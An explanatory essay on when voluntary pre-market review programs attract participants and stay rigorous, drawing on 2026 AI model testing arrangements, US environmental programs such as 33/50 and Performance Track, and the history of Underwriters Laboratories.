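# When voluntary pre-market review programs attract participation and stay rigorous

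## What is voluntary pre-market review, and when does it work?

In voluntary pre-market review, a company lets an outside party examine a product before its sale or release, though no law requires it to. In May 2026, for example, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, test their AI models before public release, which no statute required. According to NIST's notice of the agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can thoroughly examine a model's dangerous abilities. By the time of the agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

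Voluntary pre-market review was used in other fields long before AI. Private laboratories have tested electrical goods under voluntary programs since the 1890s, and US regulators have reviewed genetically engineered crops in much the same way since the 1990s. In all three fields, firms may choose not to participate, and reviewers who need them to participate have a motive to be lenient.

### What the term covers

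The reviewer, the body that examines the product, may be a government agency, a private laboratory, a professional association or an industry body. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), an overview of research on voluntary environmental programs, distinguishes programs whose terms a government sets, agreements that governments and firms negotiate, and commitments that firms or their trade associations draw up alone. Any of these can include a voluntary pre-market review if an outsider examines an actual product before customers get it and the maker could have refused. Several similar arrangements lack one of those features.

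Under licensing, pre-market review is mandatory. For example, a company may not sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The executive order on AI that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 makes review voluntary for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models about as capable as the most advanced ones, or more so. Developers of frontier models with strong enough hacking abilities may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". A bill that Senator Richard Blumenthal co-wrote would create a Department of Energy program to evaluate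 advanced AI systems and require developers to take part, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

In self-certification, no outsider checks the product. Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, worked this way for years. Federal auditors who examined the program between 2007 and 2010 found that the two agencies in charge relied on manufacturers' word that a product met the criteria, according to Coglianese and Nash. The agencies later tightened the procedure.

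A voluntary pledge covers a firm's general conduct and need not commit it to submit any particular product for review. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Nearly six weeks later, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' conduct (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Inspection after sale can find faults that appear only in use, but it comes too late to keep a product from its first customers. CAISI's agreements also provide for tests after release, which are not pre-market review.

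### Degrees of voluntariness

The legal scholar Inaraja Vera writes in *Voluntary Regulation* that people and firms eligible for a voluntary program are "free to choose whether to participate or not". How free that choice is in practice depends on what happens to a firm that refuses.

Governments can press firms to stay out of a voluntary review as well as to join one. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by arrangement with their developers, was reportedly about to go without new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The decision was not simply the firms' own. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release, and it dropped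 the request in October, according to a newspaper account cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Further along the scale, firms can lose money by refusing review. A toaster maker may be legally free to skip a laboratory's test, but shops may then refuse to stock the toaster, or an insurer may charge a higher premium. A label such as Energy Star puts less pressure on firms, since a firm without it loses only the buyers who care about it. Legislators can also encourage review without requiring it by offering a liability shield, a rule that reduces or removes a firm's liability for harm if its product passed a review or met a standard. A firm that doesn't participate remains fully exposed to lawsuits.

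Regulatory threat, the prospect that government will impose rules or penalties if firms do not cooperate, is at the far end of the range. In the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a program called 33/50, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. Coglianese and Nash note that the agency had announced plans to regulate most of those chemicals before it launched the program. Companies that joined could choose how and how quickly to make the cuts, and they got public credit for them.

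American arrangements for AI moved toward this end of the scale during June 2026. Lawyers read the June 2 order as "voluntary in form", the phrase used in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* warned that participation might prove close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that refused would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Later that month, Anthropic took two new models offline days after their release to comply with a presidential directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On June 26, OpenAI restricted its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers at the administration's request, as ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Previewing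 GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to such a process as a "long-term default" but called the company's compliance the strongest path to a wider release within weeks. OpenAI could in principle have declined, but it faced that choice just after a directive had led a rival to withdraw two models.

Scholars disagree about whether the threat of mandatory regulation helps voluntary programs. Coglianese and Nash conclude that these programs work best when mandatory regulation is a live possibility and government devotes resources to verifying what members report. Inaraja Vera accepts that a threat may help but denies that it is necessary, and argues that in some cases it reduces enrollment. The two positions draw on rather different programs, and Inaraja Vera's examples include some that pay farmers to conserve land, where payment is much of the reason to join. A review that doesn't pay developers looks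 more like the pollution programs that Coglianese and Nash survey, so their finding is probably the better guide.

### Participants times average effect

Coglianese and Borck (2009), in *Voluntary Environmental Programs*, offered a framework for judging what such programs achieve. Its core, as Coglianese and Nash restate it, is a simple product:

effect of the program = number of participants × average change in each participant

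The formula leaves out any influence on firms that never join, which Coglianese and Nash consider weak at best. Because the two terms are multiplied, the result is small if either is near zero, even when the other is large.

Participation is better measured as the share of relevant firms that submit to the review, with each firm weighted by the risk of its products. A plain count of members treats all firms alike, even though some products could do more harm than others. Suppose nine makers each sell a product with one unit of expected harm, and a tenth sells one with nine units. If only the first nine join, the program includes 90 percent of the firms but covers half of the risk.

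The average change is harder to establish because it requires comparing what members did with what they would have done without the program. Studies of the 33/50 program reached very different answers. The EPA closed the program in 1996, declaring that emissions of the 17 chemicals had fallen by half. Of the studies that Coglianese and Nash review, one credited participation with cutting toxic releases by about 28 percent over the first three years. Another found that most of the reductions attributed to the program came before it began, which suggests that firms joined to claim credit for work already done. A third found that the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared once two ozone-depleting substances were excluded, which companies had to phase out anyway under an international treaty.

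For a product review, the second term breaks down further. A reviewer changes something only when a submitted product is unsafe, the examination detects the fault, and the finding leads the maker to repair, delay or withdraw the product. The average change is roughly the product of those three rates. (Some makers will also fix a fault beforehand because they know an examination is coming. That is a real effect of the review, and the reviewer's records will not show it.)

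A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence of how rigorous a program is. The table compares four programs in a hypothetical market of 100 products, 10 of them unsafe. A strict reviewer is assumed to catch 90% of the unsafe products it reviews and never fail a safe one.

| Program | Products submitted | Final pass rate | Unsafe products still on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All join; strict reviewer refuses the products it catches | 100 | 91% | 1 |
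| All join; lax reviewer catches and refuses only one | 100 | 99% | 9 |
| Only the 90 safe products join; strict reviewer | 90 | 100% | 10 |
| All join; strict reviewer; makers repair what it catches and resubmit | 100 | 100% | 1 |

The last two programs have the same perfect pass rate, but one of them has achieved nothing. The lax program has full membership and nearly perfect results, but has removed only one in ten unsafe products. To tell such programs apart, someone has to re-examine the products. A back-check, which is a second, independent examination of a sample of cases, would expose the lax reviewer. It would expose the program that only safe products join only if the sample also included products from outside the program.

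### Strict and lax reviewers

Rigor is how reliably a review detects unsafe products and gets them changed, delayed or refused. A laboratory that finds a fault in a heater is not rigorous if nobody acts on its report. CAISI's notice refers to "voluntary product improvements", so developers decide whether to act on what its reviews find.

Rubber-stamping means approving products without an examination that could find what is wrong with them, as when a reviewer reads the maker's own summary of its tests and signs. It may come from laziness, or from a lack of staff, time or access. Review can also become lax through capture, when a reviewer comes to serve the firms it reviews instead of the people it is meant to protect. For example, a laboratory might overlook a failed test to keep a large client. In November 2026, after former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report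 to it informally, critics worried that the office's findings might be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry, according to ABC News. The report gave no instance of this happening.

Certification is a reviewer's public statement that a product or firm meets a stated standard. For example, a factory can obtain a certificate under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, if an outside auditor verifies its management system. Accreditation is the formal approval of a reviewer by a body that oversees reviewers, such as a national body that decides which auditors may issue ISO 14001 certificates.

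### Four ways to fail

Many firms may choose not to join a voluntary program. The EPA's leading one, Performance Track, had about 575 members at its peak in 2008, out of hundreds of thousands of facilities that could have joined. Energy Star, with more than 16,000 participating businesses, is an exception among the programs that Coglianese and Nash surveyed. Few companies build frontier models, so an AI review program would need far fewer members, but a single company's absence could leave much of the risk unreviewed.

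A program may also attract only firms that are already safe. They have the least to fear from a review and gain the same reputation as other participants. The review then confirms what was already true, as in the third row of the table. The firms that claimed credit in 33/50 for earlier cuts are a similar case, though they were not especially clean, since companies that joined such programs tended to be larger and to release more toxic material than those that did not.

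If reviewers become lenient, a program can suffer from adverse selection, the tendency of weak checks to attract the firms that most need the program's reputation. The EPA's Performance Track program was supposed to recognize environmental leaders, but the agency's inspector general found that some members had more regulatory violations and toxic releases than the average for their sector, and that many had not kept the commitments they made on joining. A greenhouse gas registry at the US Department of Energy checked its participants so loosely that they could report reductions while their emissions rose.

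Even a strict and honest reviewer can fail if the test measures the wrong thing. An ISO 14001 certificate covers a factory's management system, which can be well run while the factory still pollutes. In the most careful study that Coglianese and Nash found, certified facilities spent an average of only one week less out of compliance with the law than other facilities did. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the federal AI tests the White House settled in August 2026 measure hacking ability. A model could do poorly at hacking and still help someone make a biological weapon. Outsiders could not even judge how well the tests measured hacking, because the framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

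Fixing one of these failures can cause another. Programs that offer firms the largest rewards tend to attract the fewest members, because governments set demanding entry conditions for those rewards. Researchers call this the "participation paradox". The 33/50 program drew many companies while joining was easy, and efforts to continue it failed when the EPA tried to add further conditions. Under the formula, if stricter checks double the average change in each participant but drive away more than half of the participants, weighted by risk, the program achieves less overall.

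## Why do firms join a review that no law requires, and which firms join?

A firm has reason to submit to a voluntary review when it expects to gain at least as much as it gives up:

gains from joining ≥ costs of joining

A firm that joins may gain sales to customers who value the reviewer's approval, business with retailers and insurers that insist on it, a lower chance of costly regulation, fewer inspections, and less exposure to lawsuits, especially where the law offers a liability shield. It also has to pay the reviewer's fee, wait longer to release its product, hand over confidential information, and risk a bad finding, even if it is well run. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, note that an outside audit under ISO 14001 may uncover violations of the law, and that regulators may punish a firm for violations it discloses itself. They put the initial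 cost of an audited management system at $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

Managers do not always calculate this way. In their 2016 overview, Coglianese and Nash describe research in which some managers joined programs because environmental leadership was part of their company's identity, while others dismissed the same programs as paperwork. The inequality is still a useful starting point because it predicts which firms will leave a program when it becomes stricter.

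### A worked example

Suppose ten firms each sell a product that carries some risk. To join a review program, a firm must meet a standard of strictness *s*, which cuts the risk of its product by *s*. Meeting the standard costs the first firm 1 × *s*, the second 2 × *s*, and so on up to 10 × *s* for the tenth. Joining is worth the same amount to every firm.

| Value of joining | Strictness *s* | Firms that join | Total cut in risk |
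|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

At *s* = 1, the first six firms join. The sixth pays 6, and the seventh stays out because it would pay 7. At *s* = 2, the first three join. At *s* = 4, only the first joins, because the second would pay 8.

The total cut in risk can never exceed the value of joining. If *n* firms join, the total cut is *n* × *s*. The last firm to join also pays *n* × *s*, which cannot be more than joining is worth to it. A reviewer that tightens its standard without offering more in return can therefore keep the total steady at best. Doubling the value of joining doubles the total at *s* = 2.

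This result depends on how costs vary among firms. If all ten firms had the same cost of 2 × *s* and joining were worth 6, all of them would join at any strictness up to 3. Raising *s* from 1 to 3 would triple the total cut, from 10 to 30, but at *s* = 4 no firm would join. A program's managers need some idea of firms' costs to tell whether a stricter standard will help.

In every row of the table, the firms that can comply most cheaply join. Those whose products need the most work stay out. Many of the firms that join will have low costs because their products already nearly meet the standard, so the true cut in risk is smaller than *s*.

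If the reviewer does not check what firms submit, adverse selection can draw in the more dangerous firms. When a firm only has to sign a form, joining is no harder for a dangerous firm than for a safe one, and the firm with the worst record may gain the most. A demanding program with small rewards will tend to attract a few safe firms, while an undemanding one may attract many firms, including some of the worst.

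### Regulation, reputation and silence

Economists have offered three main explanations of why firms benefit from joining. One is the threat of regulation. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) modeled a regulator that offers a polluter a voluntary agreement while legislation remains possible. The firm compares the cost of the agreement with the cost of the law multiplied by its chance of passing. If a law would cost the firm $10 million and has a 30 percent chance of passing, the firm should accept any agreement that costs less than $3 million. If the chance rises to 80 percent, the limit rises to $8 million.

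Segerson and Miceli found that, for a single firm, some agreement always benefits both sides, but how much pollution it removes depends on how likely legislation is. If legislation is unlikely, the two sides still reach an agreement, but it removes less pollution. Participation alone therefore shows little about what a program achieves.

When the threat applies to a whole industry, each firm may hope that others will do the work. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut total emissions to 16 units and will tax emissions at $4 a unit if the firms miss that target. Firms that join share the necessary cut equally. The table gives the profits of firm 1 and firm 2, in that order.

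| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 joins | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If firm 1 joins, firm 2 does better by staying out ($100) than by joining ($96). But firm 1 still prefers joining alone ($84) to paying the tax ($64). The industry therefore meets its target with one firm making the whole cut while the other contributes nothing.

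Free-riding does more harm to a product review than to the agreements in these models. For pollution, this outcome is tolerable because one factory's cut can make up for another's. But if only one of two heater makers submits its heaters for review, the other's heaters are as dangerous as before.

A voluntary program may also have no threat behind it. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considered governments that turn to voluntary programs because political opposition has ruled out an environmental tax. A firm that refuses to join has little to fear, and the government can offer only modest technical help and good publicity.

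Potoski and Prakash argue that firms join voluntary programs for the reputation. Customers, neighbors and regulators cannot observe most of what a factory does, so a firm that improves on its own gets little credit. A well-known program gives its members a shared reputation that outsiders cannot use, and one member's use of it leaves just as much for the rest. Economists call this kind of benefit a club good.

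A club's reputation loses its value if every firm belongs, because membership no longer distinguishes good firms from bad ones, or if members can ignore the rules, because membership then misleads people. The club therefore has to be demanding enough to be credible, but not so demanding that firms won't join.

Firms in an industry sometimes share a reputation. Nash observed that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when firms fail to regulate themselves. This gives careful firms a reason to set up a voluntary program, which careless firms then have a reason to join to hide their poor practices.

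The third explanation, which requires neither a threat nor a club, is that firms join because buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that buyers should do this. For example, ten products might range in quality from 1 to 10, with buyers paying according to the quality they expect. If no maker submits to review, buyers expect the average, 5.5, so makers of products rated 6 or higher gain by proving their quality. Once they do, the average quality of the unreviewed products drops to 3, and the makers of products 4 and 5 gain by joining too. This continues until only the worst product remains unreviewed.

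This reasoning fails if review is expensive. Suppose it costs 2. The makers of products 8, 9 and 10 seek review first, followed by the maker of product 7 and then the maker of product 6. The remaining five products have an average quality of 3. The maker of product 5 would be left with 5 − 2 = 3 after paying for review, so it gains nothing by seeking it, and half of the products stay unreviewed.

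Buyers also have to know that a review exists, believe its results, and realize that a maker who reports no result could have taken part. In a laboratory experiment, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that receivers were not suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing, and that senders took advantage of this by withholding bad results. Finally, buyers have to care about the risk. A company that buys solvents may have no reason to pay more for cleaner air around the factory that makes them.

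### 33/50: easy entry and an unofficial reward

The EPA's 33/50 program grew out of an effort to cut emissions that the agency lacked the authority to regulate further. In the 1980s the EPA built a model to rank industrial sites by the health risks of their air emissions, and it released the results at the request of Representative Henry Waxman. *Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash 2008) reports that the results identified a few companies that posed unusually high risks while generally obeying the law. In 1989 the EPA's administrator, William Reilly, persuaded the heads of the nine highest-ranked companies to promise an 83 percent cut in their toxic air emissions by 1993. In 1991 the EPA extended the approach to thousands of companies through 33/50.

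To join, a company sent the EPA a short letter promising to reduce at least one of the 17 chemicals by any amount. The EPA supplied a one-paragraph model for the letter. The company received a certificate signed by the administrator, and the agency did not check whether the company kept its promise. An evaluation that the EPA commissioned in 1995 found that up to 40 percent of companies had received certificates for promises the agency could not quantify.

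Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, report that the EPA first invited the 509 companies with the largest chemical releases, which accounted for more than three-quarters of the total. About 64 percent of them joined. Smaller polluters joined at a much lower rate. Overall, 1,294 of the 10,167 invited companies took part, or about 13 percent, but they accounted for 59 percent of releases in 1990.

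Innes and Sam suspected that the largest polluters joined because they expected gentler treatment from regulators as well as a certificate, even though the EPA called the program "enforcement neutral". They examined about 320 manufacturers, about half of which joined. A firm that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 was 12 percentage points more likely to join than an otherwise similar firm. They estimate that by 1995 joining had reduced inspections of a firm's plants by 37 percent and the likelihood of enforcement action against a plant by 44 percent. They found no sign that firms joined to attract environmentally minded consumers.

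To tell whether the program also reduced members' pollution, researchers have to account for selection, because firms that join may differ from those that don't and might have improved anyway. Innes and Sam first estimated how likely each firm was to join, given its size, industry, past inspections and other characteristics. They then used these estimates to correct the comparison of emissions for unmeasured differences between joiners and other firms. The correction was statistically significant, so a simple comparison would have been misleading.

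After the correction, they still credited the program with cutting releases by more than 45 percent of members' average 1990 level. Most of the effect came in 1992, the first full year. They also found little evidence that firms joined to claim credit for earlier cuts. Future members had reduced their releases by only 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5 percent for non-members.

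The estimate is at the high end of the conflicting results on 33/50, and it is uncertain for two reasons. Its correction for which companies chose to join depends on an accurate model of who joins. The emissions data also came from the companies' own reports, and a company can lower its figures by changing how it estimates them. The finding about inspections is more useful for designing a review. Regulators seem to have rewarded participation with less scrutiny, which is worthwhile only if members improve.

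Members also improved in the ways the program counted. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2018) followed about 12,000 plants until 2013. While the program ran, members did more than other plants to prevent pollution and to recycle or treat it. After the program ended, only the extra recycling and treatment persisted, with a shift toward treatment. The EPA had said it preferred prevention, but it gave equal credit for cuts made by any means.

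### Performance Track and the price of a real reward

Performance Track, which the EPA ran from 2000 to 2009, required much more. A facility needed an independently assessed environmental management system, a record of complying with the law, past environmental achievements and a community outreach program. Its managers filled in a 22-page application with three community references and promised improvements in four areas. They filed a 12-page report every year and had to reapply after three years. EPA staff visited about a tenth of the members each year.

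In exchange, members received publicity, a low priority for routine inspections and a few exemptions from paperwork. The EPA valued two of these exemptions at about $1,350 per facility per year. One of them let members store hazardous waste on site for 180 days instead of 90, but some managers told Coglianese and Nash that using it would only increase their risk of a spill and a later lawsuit.

*Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) reports that the program admitted 783 facilities over its lifetime and had 547 when it closed. Five organizations owned 142 of those, including the US Postal Service with 37 and the holiday company Forever Resorts with 28. In data up to early 2004, about half of the members held no major environmental permit. The member count therefore probably overstates how much of the country's industrial pollution the program reached.

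The EPA described the members as top performers but could never demonstrate it, because it did not collect data on how emissions changed at facilities outside the program. Coglianese and Nash conducted case studies of similar facilities inside and outside the program and surveyed both groups. They did not find members to be more responsible than non-members. In *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, published in The Regulatory Review, they described the joiners as "in effect, extroverts" who liked dealing with government and community groups more than non-members did.

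Project XL, which began in 1995, offered the most valuable reward, a waiver of almost any EPA rule for a facility that could show it would achieve better results in another way. One agreement spared the chipmaker Intel 30 to 50 permit reviews a year. But each applicant had to get the support of the EPA, state regulators, and local and environmental groups, and the EPA then had to issue a formal rule for that single site. Reaching an agreement took 26 months on average. In a study of 11 early projects, companies spent about $350,000 on each proposal. President Clinton had promised 50 agreements in the first year, but the EPA took five years to reach that number.

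| Program | Main reward | What a firm had to do to join | Approximate members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Certificate | Send a short letter | 1,300 |
| Performance Track | Publicity, fewer routine inspections, minor exemptions | Pass a compliance screening and document its management system and goals | 550 |
| Project XL | Waivers of specific rules | Negotiate an agreement with regulators and local groups | 50 |

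The program that offered the largest reward drew the fewest members. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash attribute this "participation paradox" to the political risk that rewards create for the agency. A regulator that praises a company or relaxes a rule for it risks embarrassment if the company later causes a disaster. Larger favors also draw more critics who watch for mistakes. When the EPA proposed to expand Performance Track's benefits, for example, the Environmental Integrity Project and 30 other groups asked it to wait until it could show that the program justified the added benefits. An agency protects itself by screening applicants more heavily, and for many firms the extra demands outweigh the reward.

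In 2005, Coglianese and Nash rated the EPA's other partnership programs to see whether the pattern held more widely. Of the four that offered regulatory relief or similar benefits, three had the strictest entry requirements and none had the loosest. After almost three years, only three companies had qualified for one of the strict programs, which relaxed testing rules for new chemicals.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. The programs addressed different industries with different numbers of eligible firms, and Coglianese and Nash could not adjust for that. Their own comparison with ISO 14001 also shows that heavy demands do not always keep firms away. The standard made similar demands and offered no official relief from regulation, but it had about ten times as many American members as Performance Track. One likely reason is that some customers, such as Ford, required their suppliers to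 be certified. Rewards from customers do not expose a government agency to criticism, so the paradox may not apply to them.

### Who joins when nobody checks

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had demanding rules but no means of enforcing them. The industry's main American trade association launched it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 percent. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

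The association required all of its members, about 180 firms, to adopt the program's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes called for continuing reductions in waste but did not set an amount. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to verify it. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox studied the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

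King and Lenox used the program to test two opposing views. Some scholars held that clubs can work without penalties, because executives dislike being shamed in front of their peers, come to share new values, and learn better methods from one another. Others expected bad firms to join in order to hide among good ones, and members to neglect the work after joining. The results favored the second view, since dirtier firms were more likely to join and members improved more slowly than non-members.

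The study covered 1,500 chemical companies and adjusted for the size of their plants and the types of products they made, as Lenox explained in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). These adjustments make plants comparable in ways that researchers can measure, but by themselves they do not rule out that firms joined because they expected trouble reducing their pollution. Firms were also deciding whether to join the trade association as a whole, including its lobbying, and not just Responsible Care.

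A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), addressed selection by comparing members' plants with statistically equivalent plants of non-members between 1988 and 2001. It reached a harsher conclusion, that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to the comparison plants. In a companion paper, however, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by more than two-thirds. Accidents are costly to the firm and hard to conceal, which may explain why members followed the safety codes more faithfully than the pollution codes.

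The association later began to require outside certification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says his research with Lenox helped improve the program. He lists outside pressure and impartial checks among the features of programs that work.

Other voluntary environmental programs have disappointed as Responsible Care did. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled the results of earlier studies in *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2008). Overall, they found no evidence that participants improved more than non-participants, and where members monitored themselves, non-participants did better. Pooling enlarges the sample but does not remove selection bias, so the combined result is biased if the original studies failed to correct for it.

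The clearest evidence of adverse selection comes from website privacy seals. TRUSTe, a private company, sold seals that websites could display to show that they met its privacy standards. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), by the economist Benjamin Edelman, compared sites with and without the seal, using an independent service's ratings of whether a site exposed visitors to dangers such as spam and harmful downloads. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. But sites with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, whose checks were more thorough, were somewhat safer than average.

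Edelman set out to measure selection, so he did not need to separate it from the effect of joining. Elaborate commercial sites are more likely than simple ones both to buy a seal and to cause trouble, but the difference between sites with and without the seal remained when he compared only elaborate commercial sites. His measure did not quite match what TRUSTe certified, since a site can follow its privacy policy and still send spam. But the Federal Trade Commission later challenged the certification itself, alleging in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual check in more than 1,000 cases. The company settled.

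### The contrary evidence from ISO 14001

Like Responsible Care, ISO 14001 admits firms with poor records and sets no limits on pollution. But Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that certified facilities complied with the law better than they would have without certification.

Selection is a serious problem here, because law-abiding facilities may be more willing to let an auditor in. Potoski and Prakash allowed for each facility's compliance history and for the possibility that the same factors influenced both certification and compliance. They still found the small improvement already mentioned, about a week less out of compliance. In their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they reported that members also polluted less on average, but acknowledged that their results on toxic releases were "difficult to interpret".

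Potoski and Prakash offer two reasons why certification might work. Some firms break the law out of ignorance, and a management system helps them notice problems before they become violations. Others break it deliberately, and regular visits from an outside auditor make that harder. The expense may also help, since a firm that only wants a label is less likely to pay tens of thousands of dollars for it. Potoski and Prakash present their explanation as a conjecture because they had no direct evidence of why certified facilities did better. ISO 14001 differs from Responsible Care in its cost, sponsor and industries as well as its audits, so we cannot tell from comparing the two how much of the difference in results is due to the auditors.

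## How did private reviewers make their approval hard to do without?

Pressure from outsiders brought firms to three older American reviewers, as it did with ISO 14001. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has tested electrical and fire-safety goods since 1894. The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, a committee of the American Medical Association (AMA), began judging drugs in 1905. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has inspected nuclear plants since the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. INPO mostly inspects plants that are already running, so its work is not pre-market review, but utilities submit to it for similar reasons.

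None of the three had legal power to stop a sale or close a plant.

| | UL | AMA Council | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could punish a firm for staying out | Insurers, building inspectors, retailers | Medical journals that refused its advertisements | Insurers, other utilities, the federal regulator |
| Who paid for the review | Insurers at first, then manufacturers | The AMA, from its publishing income | The utilities |
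| What the reviewer examined | Samples of the product | Ingredients, claims and medical value | How people ran the plant |
| What followed approval | Unannounced factory visits | Re-examination, usually after three years | A new inspection about every two years |

### Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers in the 1890s had an interest in electrical safety because they paid for the buildings that faulty wiring burned down. In 1893 a young engineer named William Merrill inspected the electrical installations at the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago. Many of them were new and unproven, but the fair ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Merrill then opened a laboratory above a fire insurance patrol station, with insurers' backing and $350 worth of equipment. The laboratory was originally called the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, and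 its first test, in March 1894, was of a noncombustible insulating material, according to the trade magazine Electronic Design.

A manufacturer could legally sell wire without UL's approval. But an insurer could charge a building's owner more, or refuse to cover the building, if it contained equipment that UL had not approved. Owners therefore asked their builders for approved wire, and builders asked their suppliers for it. A manufacturer that did not seek approval lost customers who may never have heard of UL.

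Local law added to the pressure. The first National Electrical Code, a set of rules for safe wiring, appeared in 1897, and cities and states adopted later editions as law. The code leaves the approval of equipment to local inspectors. They cannot take every switch apart, so most accept a laboratory's listing as evidence that a product is safe. An electrician who installs an unlisted product may have to remove it. Many large retailers also insist on a listing to avoid selling lamps that start fires, although no general federal law requires one for household lamps.

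Insurers subsidized UL in its early years, and manufacturers' fees later replaced the subsidies. UL operated as a nonprofit for most of its history, but its commercial testing business, UL Solutions, sold shares to the public in 2024. Fees give a laboratory a reason to keep its clients happy, but in UL's early decades the insurers that funded it had a strong reason to want dangerous products refused.

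UL's engineers mainly tested samples of products that put out fires (such as extinguishers), resist fire (such as fire doors), or often cause it (such as electrical wire). They compared the results with a written standard. UL published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903.

The extinguishers at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre were tubes of powder that did nothing to stop a fire that killed about 600 people in December 1903. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* suggests that Merrill created a label for products that had passed testing because ones like these were so easy to sell. It dates the label service to 1906, while the encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* puts the first label, for a fire extinguisher, in 1905. Testing a sample gives little assurance about the thousands of units a factory makes afterward. According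 to the entry, Merrill also began sending inspectors to the extinguisher's factory to check that it still met the requirements, and UL soon did the same for other approved consumer products. By 1923, more than 6 million extinguishers carried the label.

UL still makes these visits, usually several times a year and without warning. The inspector compares the goods on the production line with a written description of the version that passed, and may send samples back to the laboratory. If a cheaper part has replaced the original, the manufacturer has to fix the product or ship it without the mark. The visits can catch a product that has changed since its test, but they are not a true back-check, because UL also did the original test and might not notice a mistake in it.

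It is hard to tell how many fires UL prevented, because wiring codes, materials and fire departments improved over the same decades. So many manufacturers also sought UL's mark that few comparable products were left untested.

In the 1970s federal law strengthened UL's position. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which Congress created in 1970, required employers to use approved electrical equipment. Its early rules named UL and Factory Mutual, a laboratory with its own ties to insurers, and gave other laboratories no workable way to qualify. A competitor, MET Laboratories of Baltimore, went to court. In 1988 OSHA replaced the two names with criteria that any laboratory could try to meet.

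Under that scheme, OSHA recognizes a laboratory only if it can test to the relevant standards, inspects production at factories, and monitors how manufacturers use its mark. The laboratory must also be independent of the manufacturers whose products it tests and of the employers who use those products. OSHA now recognizes about 20 laboratories and audits them. This form of accreditation ended UL's privileged place without ending the demand for review.

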